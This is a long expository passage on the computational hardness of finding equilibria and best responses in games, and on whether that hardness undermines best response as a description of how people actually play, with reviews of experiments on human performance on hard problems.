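Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that such adjustment always stops. His proof uses a sum that adds, for each road, the delay with one driver, the delay with two, and so on up to the number using it, and then adds up the results for all the roads. In the example this sum goes from 18 to 17 to 15, falling each time by exactly the delay the mover saved. A game is called a potential game if it has a function that matches every player's gain or loss in this way. With whole-number delays, the sum drops by at least 1 at every move, and it can't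 fall for ever, so the moves must end.

It can keep falling for a very long time, though, because a 100-digit delay fits on one line but leaves room for an astronomical number of small improvements. Fabrikant and his co-authors proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in PLS, when drivers have different origins and destinations. They also proved that from some starting points, every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. A single driver's best response is only a shortest-path calculation, which a navigation device can do in a moment.

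In their simplest construction, which has no roads, each player is a true-or-false variable, and each condition requires that three variables not all be equal. A condition of weight *w* has one resource for "true" and one for "false". Each resource costs its users *w* if all three players choose it and nothing otherwise. An equilibrium is then a setting of the variables that no change to a single variable can improve, and finding one is a standard hard problem in PLS.

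If all the drivers share an origin and a destination, a central planner can compute an equilibrium in polynomial time by minimising Rosenthal's sum directly. For general congestion games, *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* shows that even finding an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut her cost by a given factor such as 2 or 1,000, is PLS-complete.

### Nearly an equilibrium

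Mixed equilibria are easier to approximate. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. If all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every set of strategies is therefore a 1-equilibrium.

Two best responses are enough to reach ε = ½ in a two-player game. The row player picks any action, the column player finds his best response to it, and the row player finds her best response to that. She then tosses a coin to choose between her two actions, while he always plays his. Half the time she is already playing her best response, so she can gain at most ½ by switching. His action is a best response to the first of hers, which she plays half the time, so he can gain at most ½ too. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the smallest ε that known polynomial-time algorithms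 guarantee is about 0.3095 for two players and ½ for three, and it approaches 1 as the number of players grows.

In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed how to find an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game for any ε > 0. They start from an exact equilibrium of a game with *N* actions per player, draw *k* actions at random from each player's mixture, and let each player randomise evenly over the draws. Each action then earns roughly what it earned against the opponent's original mixture. For all *N* of these averages to be accurate to within about ε, *k* has to grow only as $\log N/\varepsilon^2$. Some pair of lists of that length is therefore an ε-equilibrium, and trying all the pairs finds one in time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$. This is quasi-polynomial, because for fixed ε the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of *N*. The method is still impractical,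 since with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ is already about 690.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed ε this is nearly the best possible time, if End of the Line takes exponential time. The square root in an earlier argument by Babichenko and colleagues explains where the odd running time comes from. Start with *n* small players like those in the halving game, and suppose that finding a rough equilibrium among them takes about $2^n$ steps. Two big players divide the small ones between them, in blocks of about $\sqrt{n}$. An action for a big player names one block and a choice for everybody in it, so there are roughly $N = 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ actions, and side games make the big players spread their attention evenly over the blocks. Then

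$$2^n = \left(2^{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{\sqrt{n}} = N^{\log_2 N}.$$

Babichenko and colleagues needed an extra conjecture, which they called "PCP for PPAD", that finding strategies that leave most of the small players close to best-responding is as hard as finding ones that do so for all of them. Rubinstein avoided the conjecture by using error-correcting codes.

Three papers from 2026 sharpen the picture, each on the assumption that End of the Line takes exponential time:

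- Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, shows that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the 2003 exponent is essentially unavoidable as ε shrinks. Earlier techniques gave only $1/\varepsilon$. This result also uses PCP for PPAD.
- Deng and colleagues show that for every fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.
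- Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, studies games in which only the number of people making each choice matters, as with commuters picking a route. With *n* players and a fixed number of choices, polynomial-time methods reach an error of $n^{-0.99}$. At an error of $1/n$, three choices are enough to require quasi-polynomial time.

### What the bounds assume in December 2026

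Whether P equals NP is still unknown. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity on 3 December that he believes the two differ and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". If P equals NP, the problems in PPAD and PLS are easy, but they could also be easy even if P and NP differ.

In October, an algorithm refuted the exponential-time hypothesis by solving *k*-SAT, the version of 3-SAT with up to *k* variables in each condition, in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for *n* variables. The factor multiplying *n* goes to zero as *n* grows, but at a million variables it is still about 0.97, before multiplying by the constant that the notation hides. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to saying that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$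 for any fixed δ above zero. They show that most bounds based on the exponential-time hypothesis survive with a slightly smaller exponent, including the bound for the newcomer's problem of choosing whom to link to. The network that encodes a 3-SAT problem grows only in proportion to the list of conditions, so under the 1990 hypothesis no algorithm finds her best response in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$ on every network of *n* nodes.

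Rubinstein's bound assumes a different hypothesis, the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, under which End of the Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where *n* is the length of the two programs and the tilde allows for factors that are powers of log *n*. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms save a factor of this kind, so they "do not directly contradict" the hypothesis. They do not support it either. The evidence for it comes from older proofs that an algorithm needs exponentially many steps if it can run the two programs but not read their code. An algorithm that reads the code might do better.

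There has also been progress on PCP for PPAD. Deng and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint with a proof of it, while *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) mentions the announcement but still treats it as a hypothesis. Given the proof, Golowich's bound depends only on the hypothesis about End of the Line.

A weaker hypothesis would still rule out polynomial time. Babichenko and colleagues remark that their argument works if the problem about small players takes time $2^{n^{\alpha}}$ for some α above ½. With α = 0.9, the two-player bound becomes about $N^{(\log N)^{0.8}}$ instead of $N^{\log N}$.

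## Does computational hardness count against best response as a description of players?

Economists who assume that everyone best-responds usually want to predict what drivers, bidders and firms will do. The prediction looks doubtful if nobody can carry out the calculation behind it. The idea that computational complexity sets a "minimal plausibility requirement" for such predictions goes back to a 1989 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel, according to *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026).

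### The argument and its premises

Applied to the newcomer who must choose which nodes of a network to link to, the argument runs as follows:

1. Players choose by feasible procedures, which here means procedures that run in polynomial time.
2. They may face any game of a certain kind, such as a network of any size and shape.
3. Unless P = NP, no feasible procedure finds a best response in every game of that kind.
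4. So, unless P = NP, players do not play a best response in some of these games.

The conclusion follows, and a stronger one does too. If P ≠ NP, any feasible rule must go wrong in infinitely many cases, as van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) point out in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*. Suppose a newcomer's rule picked the wrong links in only 50 networks. She could write the right answers for those 50 on a card and check it before using the rule. The card and the rule together would be a feasible procedure that never fails, which P ≠ NP rules out.

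Computational hardness can't show that a best response is too hard to compute for a particular network, because there is always a procedure that has that network's answer stored and outputs it. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, concludes that a limit on computing time constrains how a person's choices vary across all the problems she might face, but has no implications for any one of them.

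The conclusion also does not determine which heuristic players use. It is consistent with a newcomer who links to everyone and with one who adjusts one link at a time. Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), distinguishes what people can do, which complexity theory helps to answer, from what they will do when a problem is too hard for them.

In some games, each player can easily compute a best response, but an equilibrium is hard to find, as when drivers with different origins and destinations choose routes. For these games, the first premise must apply to the whole group, meaning that all the players' adjustments together amount to a feasible procedure. It then follows that some groups will not reach equilibrium in any reasonable time.

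### Easy cases and small games

The hardness theorems concern the worst case, so the games people actually play may be easy. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* that this objection is to the definition of rationality. A procedure might take a minute on 99 per cent of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and, if it had no answer, pick something reasonable. She would always stay within her time limit but would sometimes fail to optimise, and the standard definition requires her to optimise every time.

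This reply saves the conclusion but makes it less interesting. An economist whose model is right 99 per cent of the time has little reason to drop it. Even infinitely many failures can be rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only 1,000 among the first million numbers. The argument counts against best response as a working approximation only if hard cases come up often, and no worst-case theorem can show that.

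Real games also have a fixed size, as chess does on its 64 squares, while the theorems describe how difficulty grows with size. Camara defends studying growth because the theorist then need not guess how fast a person thinks or how many decisions she faces. A grocery shopper does face many, since she chooses among hundreds or thousands of products. But a game with 30 yes-or-no decisions has about a billion combinations, which a computer can check quickly, though a person checking one a second would need 34 years. Even problems solvable in polynomial time can be too hard for people, who struggle to add a long column of figures although the work grows only in proportion to its length. So in a small game the theorems don't count against best response, but it may still be too hard for an unaided player to compute.

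A defender of best response can also claim that players meet only games with some feature that makes a best response easy to compute. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, accept this defence and compare it to the flight of birds, which works in normal weather and fails in a violent enough storm. Many hard problems have a method whose running time grows steeply only in one feature *k*, for instance as $2^k \times n$ for a problem of size *n*, so the method is fast on very large problems as long as *k* stays small. The defender has to name the feature, prove that it makes the problem easy, and show that real games have it. The newcomer's problem is easy on a network without loops, but few real networks lack them.

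### Players who act as if they optimised

In the best-known defence of optimising models, *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. His example was an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by supposing that he solves equations, even though he does not.

This is a good answer to the objection that players don't know the formulas. It works less well against hardness, because the theorems apply to the replies themselves, however the player arrives at them. If a newcomer chose the best links in every network, we could use her choices to find smallest dominating sets. Camara remarks that such a person would be an important discovery, since her choices would give efficient solutions to problems that have defeated computer scientists for decades.

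Van Rooij and her co-authors examined a version of the defence from cognitive science, where Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford had compared people to birds, which fly without knowing aerodynamics. The paper distinguishes five things that "as if" might mean:

- People might reach the optimum by some physical process that isn't computation. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles solve an NP-hard problem about the shortest network joining a set of points, but the claim did not hold up, and no known physical process does such a thing.
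- The calculation might be unconscious. But NP-hardness covers every algorithm, conscious or not.
- Evolution or learning might have done the work in advance. It would have had to store an answer for every situation, and people deal with an unlimited number of new ones.
- People might use rules of thumb. Their behaviour then differs from the optimum in infinitely many cases, so the rule describes them and the optimum does not.
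- People might come close to the optimum. This is possible for some hard problems and provably impossible for others unless P = NP, so whoever proposes it must show that it is possible for the problem in question.

The last of these works for the newcomer when a link costs 1.5, because linking to everyone keeps her cost within a quarter of the lowest possible. By assuming a best response, a modeller can then predict her costs fairly well, but not her links.

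A narrower version of Friedman's position is still defensible. People may act as if they optimised in the situations they normally meet, and a modeller who studies only those situations then loses nothing by assuming that they optimise. Observed choices may not settle whether hardness rules out optimisation either. Camara cites a 2011 result by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman about consumers choosing bundles of goods. If any preferences can explain a finite record of their purchases, then preferences that are easy to optimise can explain it too.

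A related defence is that traders in a market might together find an equilibrium that none of them could find alone. The computer scientist Kamal Jain replied, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." A market consists of people and machines exchanging messages, and a computer could simulate them step by step. If markets always reached equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for a problem that seems to have none. Adding traders doesn't help much either. If a problem with *n* variables takes $2^n$ steps, a million traders who divide the work perfectly can handle only about 20 more variables than one trader can.

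Jain's remark assumes that the laptop has all the data. Hamilton and colleagues recall Friedrich Hayek's argument that nobody has all of it, because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among its members. A market may therefore gather information better than any central planner and still be unable to solve a problem that would be hard even with all the information in one place.

In 1976 Simon called behaviour substantively rational if it suits a person's goals in her circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Friedman's billiard player is substantively rational, and the defence leaves the study of the player's procedure to others. Hardness connects the two kinds of rationality, because nobody can behave in a way that no feasible procedure can produce, however well it would suit their goals.

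The hardness of computing best responses matters most to economists who want predictions from their models. The economist Ariel Rubinstein (not the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein, who proved the bound on approximate equilibria) doubts that models are for prediction. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), he wrote that he sees little difference between a model and a fable. A fable about a fox can teach something about flattery even though foxes do not talk, and a model of perfect best-responders can show how a fine affects a driver's incentives even though no driver computes an equilibrium. On this view, hardness is a reason to use a different model when the subject is reasoning itself.

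### Are heuristics any easier?

A heuristic is usually easy to follow, but guaranteeing a good result may be as hard as guaranteeing the best one, so the ease of heuristics does not by itself show that players must use them.

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham warned in 2012 that settling for "good enough" does not by itself make a problem tractable. In the list of conditions on true-or-false variables, where each condition names three different variables, a player who is content to meet seven in eight conditions has an easy task, because random settings achieve this on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that the task is NP-hard if she aims for any fixed share above seven in eight, even when some setting meets every condition. The difficulty depends on where she sets her aspiration, and she cannot tell from the list in advance where it becomes too high.

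Predicting what others will do can be just as hard. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Yi Liu (2026) studied a person who sees a signal, knows exactly what process produced it, and must choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose the city publishes the software that schedules the parking inspector, along with a daily bulletin that the software generates. A driver with €11 in his pocket keeps €9 if he buys a ticket. If he doesn't, he keeps €1 if the inspector checks and €11 if she stays away. By ignoring the bulletin and always buying a ticket, he guarantees himself at least 9/11 of the best expected amount, or about 82 per cent. Liu's theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time rule can guarantee a larger share after every possible bulletin from every possible program. If he only needs to do well on most days and the software produces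 a modest number of different bulletins, he can do better by running it many times to see which bulletins tend to go with a visit.

An equilibrium can still be hard to find when less is required of every player. Ahunbay and colleagues required only that no player choose her worst action against the others' actions. One player can avoid her worst action with a few comparisons, but deciding whether all players can do so at once is NP-complete in succinctly represented games.

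Having many heuristics doesn't help either. A newcomer who knows twenty polynomial-time rules for choosing links can apply them all, calculate what each set of links would cost her, and keep the set with the lowest cost, still in polynomial time. If, for every network, at least one of the rules found her best response, she would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, there are networks in which all twenty rules fail, and the same holds for any fixed number of rules.

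The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each suited to certain situations, and that evolution and learning have matched the heuristics to the situations. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) questioned whether any process of adaptation could do this. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the problem. It models an environment as a list of situations, each specifying which events are present or absent and which actions would be satisfactory. A heuristic is a short checklist, such as "if event 3 is present, take action A; otherwise, if event 7 is absent, take action B; otherwise take action C". A toolbox is a set of checklists plus one more that selects among them. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that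 picks a satisfactory action in at least a given share of situations.

With 20 events and ten actions there are about $5 \times 10^{57}$ possible toolboxes, and finding a good one is NP-hard. The proof starts from dominating sets. For example, a nurse must send home healthy people, who have no symptoms, and keep everyone who has one of a hundred illnesses, each with its own set of symptoms. Her checklist must include at least one symptom of every illness, or she will mistake some patients for healthy people. Using the checklist takes seconds, but finding the shortest one is the newcomer's problem again, with illnesses as the nodes she must reach and symptoms as the links she can buy.

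Rich and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist and when there are only two actions. It also stays hard when the environment changes by one event, action or situation at a time and the player starts each step with a toolbox that suited the previous environment. They object that an appeal to evolution does not explain how people came to have a good toolbox, but they do not conclude that the toolbox theory is false.

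The theorems showing that good heuristics are hard to find are also worst-case results. A supporter of the toolbox can answer that our ancestors lived in environments where good heuristics were easy to find, but must then allow a supporter of best response to make the same argument about games. The theorems count against theories in which people's rules of thumb are reliably well chosen, but not against a model that assumes only that players copy their opponent's last move. Such a model doesn't require that copying suits their situation or that anyone searched for the best rule.

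### Deciding how long to think

Economists can also keep optimisation by assuming that the player picks the procedure with the highest payoff after subtracting a penalty for the thinking it requires. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a programme of this kind for psychology, treating human thought as the optimal use of limited computing resources.

Choosing a procedure is also a decision, which leads to a regress. Suppose the newcomer could spend an hour looking for a better set of links. The hour is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the value of her time. To estimate the saving, she has to consider how much people usually gain from searching similar networks, and she must decide how long to spend on that estimate, and so on. John Conlisk described this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). Each new problem is larger than the last, because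 it includes the last problem and the time and effort needed to solve it.

Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* (1991) gives conditions under which the infinite series of decisions about how to decide can fit into one consistent model, where the player's choice is optimal given how she sees the problem. This answers the worry that the idea makes no sense, but it does not give the player a way to work out the solution, so the computational difficulty remains.

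The regress is less of a problem if the theorist claims only that people's procedures are efficient, not that people chose them by calculation. The best procedure, once the effort of thinking is counted, is by definition one the player can carry out, whereas a best response may be too hard to compute. But it is unclear how she would come to have this procedure, and the toolbox theorems suggest that neither learning nor evolution can guarantee that she will. In practice, people stop deliberating about how to decide out of habit, by imitation, or because time runs out. Simon's house seller never works out whether his way of adjusting his aspiration level is optimal. A theorist also has to stop somewhere, for example by assuming that thinking takes no effort or that players weigh the effort perfectly. We need evidence about behaviour to choose between these assumptions.

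### What a player limited to polynomial time can do

Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* studies which kinds of optimising remain possible when computing time is limited. A person makes *n* decisions at once, each from its own short menu, and any combination of choices is allowed. The outcome is a list of random amounts, one for each decision. A choice rule specifies what she picks from every set of menus she could face. Camara calls the rule rational if, for some continuous utility function, it always maximises expected utility. The rule is tractable if a Turing machine can compute her choices in time polynomial in the length of the menus' description. With two options per decision, that length grows in proportion to *n*, while the number of possible combinations is $2^n$.

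The first theorem assumes that P ≠ NP and that the decisions are interchangeable, as when each of them yields money. If a choice rule is then both rational and tractable, its utility function must have the form

$$u(x_1,\dots,x_n) = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + \dots + f(x_n).$$

A person with such a utility function can make each decision without considering the others. Psychologists call this habit narrow choice bracketing, and experimenters have often observed it. The bidder whose items' values simply add up also treats each auction separately.

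One of Camara's examples shows why other utility functions cause trouble. A shopper can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each kind of fruit, she chooses between a ticket that delivers a piece if a coin lands heads and one that delivers a piece if it lands tails. If she picks heads for apples and tails for pears, she is sure to eat. If she considers each fruit alone, the two tickets look equally good, so she may pick heads for both and go hungry half the time.

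Now replace the coin with a random draw from a list of conditions, each on two variables, such as "variable 4 is true, or variable 17 is false". Each fruit stands for a variable and has a "true" ticket and a "false" ticket. A ticket delivers a piece of its fruit whenever that setting of the variable meets the drawn condition. The shopper eats if at least one piece arrives, so her chance of eating is the share of conditions that her settings meet. Maximising that chance means finding the settings that meet the most conditions, which is NP-hard. Camara's proof extends this idea to every interchangeable utility function that is not a sum.

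The theorem is awkward for finance, where textbook investors care about their total income and dislike risk. Their utility is a curved function of the total, so it is not a sum of separate terms. Such an investor cannot maximise expected utility over all possible menus in polynomial time, so an investor limited to polynomial time must either be indifferent to risk or sometimes fail to optimise. Like the argument from hardness in general, this applies to the whole range of menus she might face. An investor who only meets a few kinds of menu could have a rule that suits them, though Camara asks why those menus should take priority over the others.

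If the decisions aren't interchangeable, Camara finds that a tractable maximiser can do a little better than considering each one separately. Someone choosing a home, sunscreen and a winter coat can first decide what to buy in each possible location and then choose the location. This works only if few decisions interact. Camara's proof of that limit assumes a version of the exponential-time hypothesis that the algorithms of October 2026 refuted. A similar theorem with a slightly looser limit probably survives, as most bounds based on that hypothesis do.

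Camara's last theorem assumes only a strengthened form of P ≠ NP, which those algorithms do not contradict. The assumption is that no polynomial-time method solves 3-SAT, even with a short piece of extra information for each length of input. Under this assumption, for many goals, including the shopper's, no tractable rule that maximises the expected value of any utility function can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best payoff, though other tractable rules can. If the shopper goes through the fruits one at a time and always takes the ticket that adds more to her chance of eating, she ends up with at least half the best possible chance. Her choices then do not maximise any continuous utility function, so an economist who tested them against the standard axioms would classify her as irrational.

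## Do people play worse when the problem is computationally harder?

The hardness theorems cannot show whether people fail on the problems that are hard for computers, but experimenters have tested this by giving people problems whose computational difficulty can be measured. As a problem gets harder, people might make more mistakes, switch to a simpler procedure, or give up. Inattention, or stakes too low to justify the effort, could produce some of the same behaviour.

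### More mistakes

In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and a person tries to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems of 10 or 12 items, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. They paid participants more the closer a selection's value came to the maximum.

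Their measure of difficulty starts from the greedy rule, which adds items in order of value per kilo. Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth $12, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $9 each. The greedy rule takes the $12 item and then has no room for another. The best selection is the two $9 items, which a person can find by putting one of them in first and then following the greedy rule. The difficulty *k* is the number of items she has to put in correctly before the greedy rule can do the rest, which is 1 in this example. With 12 items there are 495 ways to choose the first four, so a problem with *k* = 4 takes far more searching than one with *k* = 0.

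The participants found the best selection in 37.4 per cent of attempts, compared with about 10 per cent for random search. Success fell as *k* rose, and ranged from 74 per cent on the easiest problem to under 3 per cent on the hardest. *Not so smart?*, a later study of so-called smart drugs, used the same eight problems. Its participants solved 50.3 per cent, and success again fell as *k* rose from 0 to 4.

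Another formal measure of complexity, the size of the table that a standard computer method fills in, did not predict success. Murawski and Bossaerts had expected this, because the table is much too large for human working memory. A measure seems to predict human mistakes only if it counts steps that people could take.

Despite their mistakes, people made selections worth 97.4 per cent of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3 per cent for a full knapsack packed at random. Across the eight problems, people came closest to the maximum value on those they solved least often. As with the newcomer to the network, assuming that people optimise predicts their earnings well but not their selections.

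A knapsack problem with more items takes longer for a person to read as well as for a computer to solve, so Franco, Doroc and colleagues compared problems of the same size in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (2022). One group of people saw lists of conditions on five true-or-false variables, with each condition shown as a light bulb with three switches, and had to say whether some setting of the variables would light every bulb. Five variables have 32 settings, and each condition rules out four of them. With 10 random conditions, about eight settings are left on average, so the answer is nearly always yes. With 35 conditions, the average is 0.3 and the answer is nearly always no. With 24, about half of the lists have a solution. When there are many variables, computer algorithms take longest on lists with about this chance of having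 a solution.

A second group had to say whether a route of a given length could connect 20 cities, and Franco and colleagues also used their earlier data on knapsack problems with six items. In all three tasks, people did worse on problems near the boundary between those where the answer is yes and those where it is no. Compared with other problems, their odds of answering correctly were about an eighth as high for the routes, a fifth as high for the light bulbs and a quarter as high for the knapsacks. Someone who got 95 per cent of the other route problems right would get about 70 per cent of those near the boundary right.

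Inattention does not explain this pattern well, because people worked longer on the problems they got wrong more often. They spent about 16 seconds more on the hard light-bulb problems, after allowing for the number of conditions, and about 5 seconds more on the hard route problems. They also clicked more. The number of conditions affected how long they took but not how often they were right.

These results show that people have trouble with the same problems as algorithms, but they don't show that NP-hardness is the reason. Problems near the boundary are close calls, and people make more mistakes on close calls even in easy tasks, such as judging which of two nearly equal lines is longer. Franco and colleagues point out that their measures also apply to problems in P. A computer can check 32 settings instantly, and a test with a fixed number of variables cannot measure how quickly the work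 grows as variables are added.

Chess provides evidence from experienced players who care about the result. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for almost every position with six or fewer pieces, so researchers can tell whether a move wins, draws or loses. Salant and Spenkuch (2025), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, measured a move's complexity by its depth, the number of moves until checkmate if the winner tries to shorten the game and the loser tries to prolong it. They also used its width, the number of replies open to the opponent. Both are rough guides to how many positions a player would have to examine.

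In an experiment, 3,966 online players each judged whether a highlighted move was winning, drawing or losing in up to 25 positions. Increasing depth by one standard deviation, about 14 moves, raised the error rate by 9 percentage points. Increasing width by one standard deviation, about five replies, raised it by 2 points. Salant and Spenkuch then studied about 227 million endgame decisions by some 237,000 experienced players on the website Lichess, in positions with at least one winning move. Players chose a move that gave up the win 6 per cent of the time. They went on to win 31 per cent of those games, compared with 74 per cent after a winning move. Players chose a winning move 13.9 percentage points less often when it was one standard deviation deeper, but chose losing moves slightly more often when they were deeper.

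Most of these games were fast, and the median player spent one second on a move. In an earlier draft, Salant and Spenkuch found that skill and extra time both reduce the harm that complexity does. But time pressure and low stakes don't fully explain why people play worse in complex positions. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) examined more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 games between professionals and found that, among moves that took the same time to decide, those in more complex positions were worse.

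How well people play also varies among games that complexity theory classes as equally easy, such as those with two actions for each player. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices by 4,900 people in 2,416 such games. They estimated how erratic people's choices were in each game and looked for features that predicted it. Their index of complexity includes the number of steps of reasoning needed to reach equilibrium, how hard it is to trade off one action's payoffs against the other's, and how unequal the players' payoffs are. People took longer over games that scored higher (a correlation of 0.21). In a second experiment with 500 new games, they were also less sure that they had chosen well (0.24). These correlations are weak, and the index is based on behaviour, not on the number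 of steps a computer would need. Still, they suggest that players can miss a best response in games where the hardness theorems do not apply.

### Simpler procedures

A player who finds a calculation too long may do a shorter one instead. Salant and Spenkuch looked for this in the Lichess data by asking whether players choose the other winning moves more or less often when one winning move becomes harder to judge. A player who considers moves one at a time and takes the first that looks good enough, as Simon described, will pass over the harder move more often and so choose the others more often. A player who compares her estimates of several moves and takes the highest should choose the others less often, because her estimate of the harder move varies more and so will more often be the highest.

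In the data, the other winning moves gained. Salant and Spenkuch also tested the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 decisions each separately, and the test rejected maximising for more than 80 per cent of them. A taste for quick wins could also turn players away from deep moves, but the result held in positions where even the quickest win was more than 50 moves away, and when the researchers compared moves of equal depth but different width. The test assumes that complexity does not affect which moves a maximiser considers. If she fails to notice complicated moves and picks the best of the rest, the other winning moves will gain too.

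In *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (2020), Ryan Oprea measured how much people dislike complicated procedures. He asked 275 people to follow 14 rules, such as "choose X until you see B, then switch to Y forever", while a computer showed them random letters. Each rule corresponds to a finite automaton, and the automaton for this example has two states. Oprea then asked how much extra pay they would need to follow each rule again instead of typing the same letter repeatedly for $2.

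| Rule | States | Average extra pay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch once and never switch back | 2 | $0.69 |
| Switch back and forth | 2 | $1.00 |
| Wait for three Bs, switch, then start again after an A | 4 | $1.23 |
| Four separate instructions in a loop | 4 | $1.73 |

Each additional state added about $0.24, or 20 per cent of the average cost. Adding another event to watch for, without adding a state, added half as much. The third rule has as many states as the fourth, but people can count Bs instead of tracking most of the states. Oprea's subjects also failed to simplify a four-state rule equivalent to a two-state one. They wanted $1.79 to follow the four-state version and $1.00 to follow the two-state one.

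The median subject made only one mistake in 14 rules, so the price did not simply reflect a fear of making mistakes. After following a complicated rule ten times, subjects who had made almost no mistakes from the start wanted about $0.48 less to follow it again, which is the price of two states. About half of this reduction disappeared when Oprea changed the letters in the rule.

Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether this dislike changes the rules people adopt. Subjects chose repeatedly between options and learned about the payoffs as they went. The best procedure required keeping track of past results, and most subjects used a simpler one with fewer states, which often earned less. When a computer tracked and organised the results for them, they switched to the best procedure.

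Subjects used the best procedure on the same kind of task once the computer did the tracking, which indifference to the payoffs would not explain. But the simpler rules they used without this help don't show that the best one was beyond them. They may have judged that the extra money was not worth the mental effort, in which case higher pay would have changed their choice. This evidence gives more support to models in which players weigh mental effort against payoffs than to the argument from hardness, which concerns what players cannot do however much they are paid. The hardness theorems also concern the work of finding a strategy, while the number of states measures the work of following one, so a best response that takes years to find may need only a few states to play.

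### Complexity in a bargaining game

Most of these experiments give one person a problem to solve. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) varied the complexity of a game. Three players divide a prize by majority vote. In each round one of them proposes a division, and if every proposal fails, they get fixed default payments. The experiment had versions with one, two and three rounds.

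Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol propose in that order, over three rounds, with defaults of 10, 30 and 50 cents and a dollar to divide. In equilibrium, Alice keeps the whole dollar with Carol's support, even though Bob's lower default makes him look like the cheaper ally. In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 10 cents and leave Bob with nothing. Bob can therefore buy Alice's vote for 10 cents in the second round and leave Carol with nothing, so Carol has no reason to reject any offer in the first round.

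The experimenters recruited students at Caltech, where the average score on the mathematics section of the SAT admission test is 795, and at the University of California, Irvine, where it is 675. They studied only players who had played the game before. The table covers offers that gave a real share to just one other player. The three-round figures for Irvine come from games in which everyone knew the order of proposers in advance.

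| Rounds | Offers to the wrong ally, Caltech | Offers to the wrong ally, Irvine |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 1% |
| Two | 12% | nearly two-thirds |
| Three | 25% | 46% |

With three rounds, the Irvine students did little better than a coin toss. Equal splits also became more common, rising from 9 per cent of Caltech students' offers to the right ally in the one-round game to 62 per cent in the three-round game. In these offers, the proposer's average share fell from 77 per cent to just over half. A general liking for fairness can't explain the change, because a player who reasons backwards can reduce every longer game to a one-round game. Agranov and colleagues note that earlier experiments on bargaining between two people had mixed results, and in one of them a second round made the outcomes less equal.

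The proposers' generous offers to weak allies were far from equilibrium but close to a best response to how people actually voted. In the longer games, voters cared more about fairness and, like the proposers, had trouble working out the game. They often failed to see that their position was weak, so an offer that exploited them was likely to fail.

The experiment is evidence against equilibrium as a prediction, but players deviate from it because reasoning backwards is difficult, not because of NP-hardness, since a computer solves the three-round game in a few steps.

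### Giving up

The experiments show little of the early stopping that inattention and low stakes would cause, particularly on hard problems. Participants in the light-bulb and route tasks worked longer on hard problems, and those packing knapsacks went on searching well after their selections had stopped improving. Murawski and Bossaerts remark that this breaks a basic economic rule, that people should stop when the gain from another minute's work no longer justifies the effort. The continued searching also fits badly with the idea that people settle for a satisfactory value, since they would then stop as soon as they reached it.

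People stopped after an average of 172 of the 240 seconds available, and they submitted many wrong selections with time left. Some may have given up, while others may have believed they had the best selection or decided that a slightly better one was not worth the trouble. Their pay depended on how close they came to the maximum, so they had little to gain by continuing. The closest measure of giving up in Oprea's experiment is how much people would pay to avoid a rule, and low stakes could explain that too.

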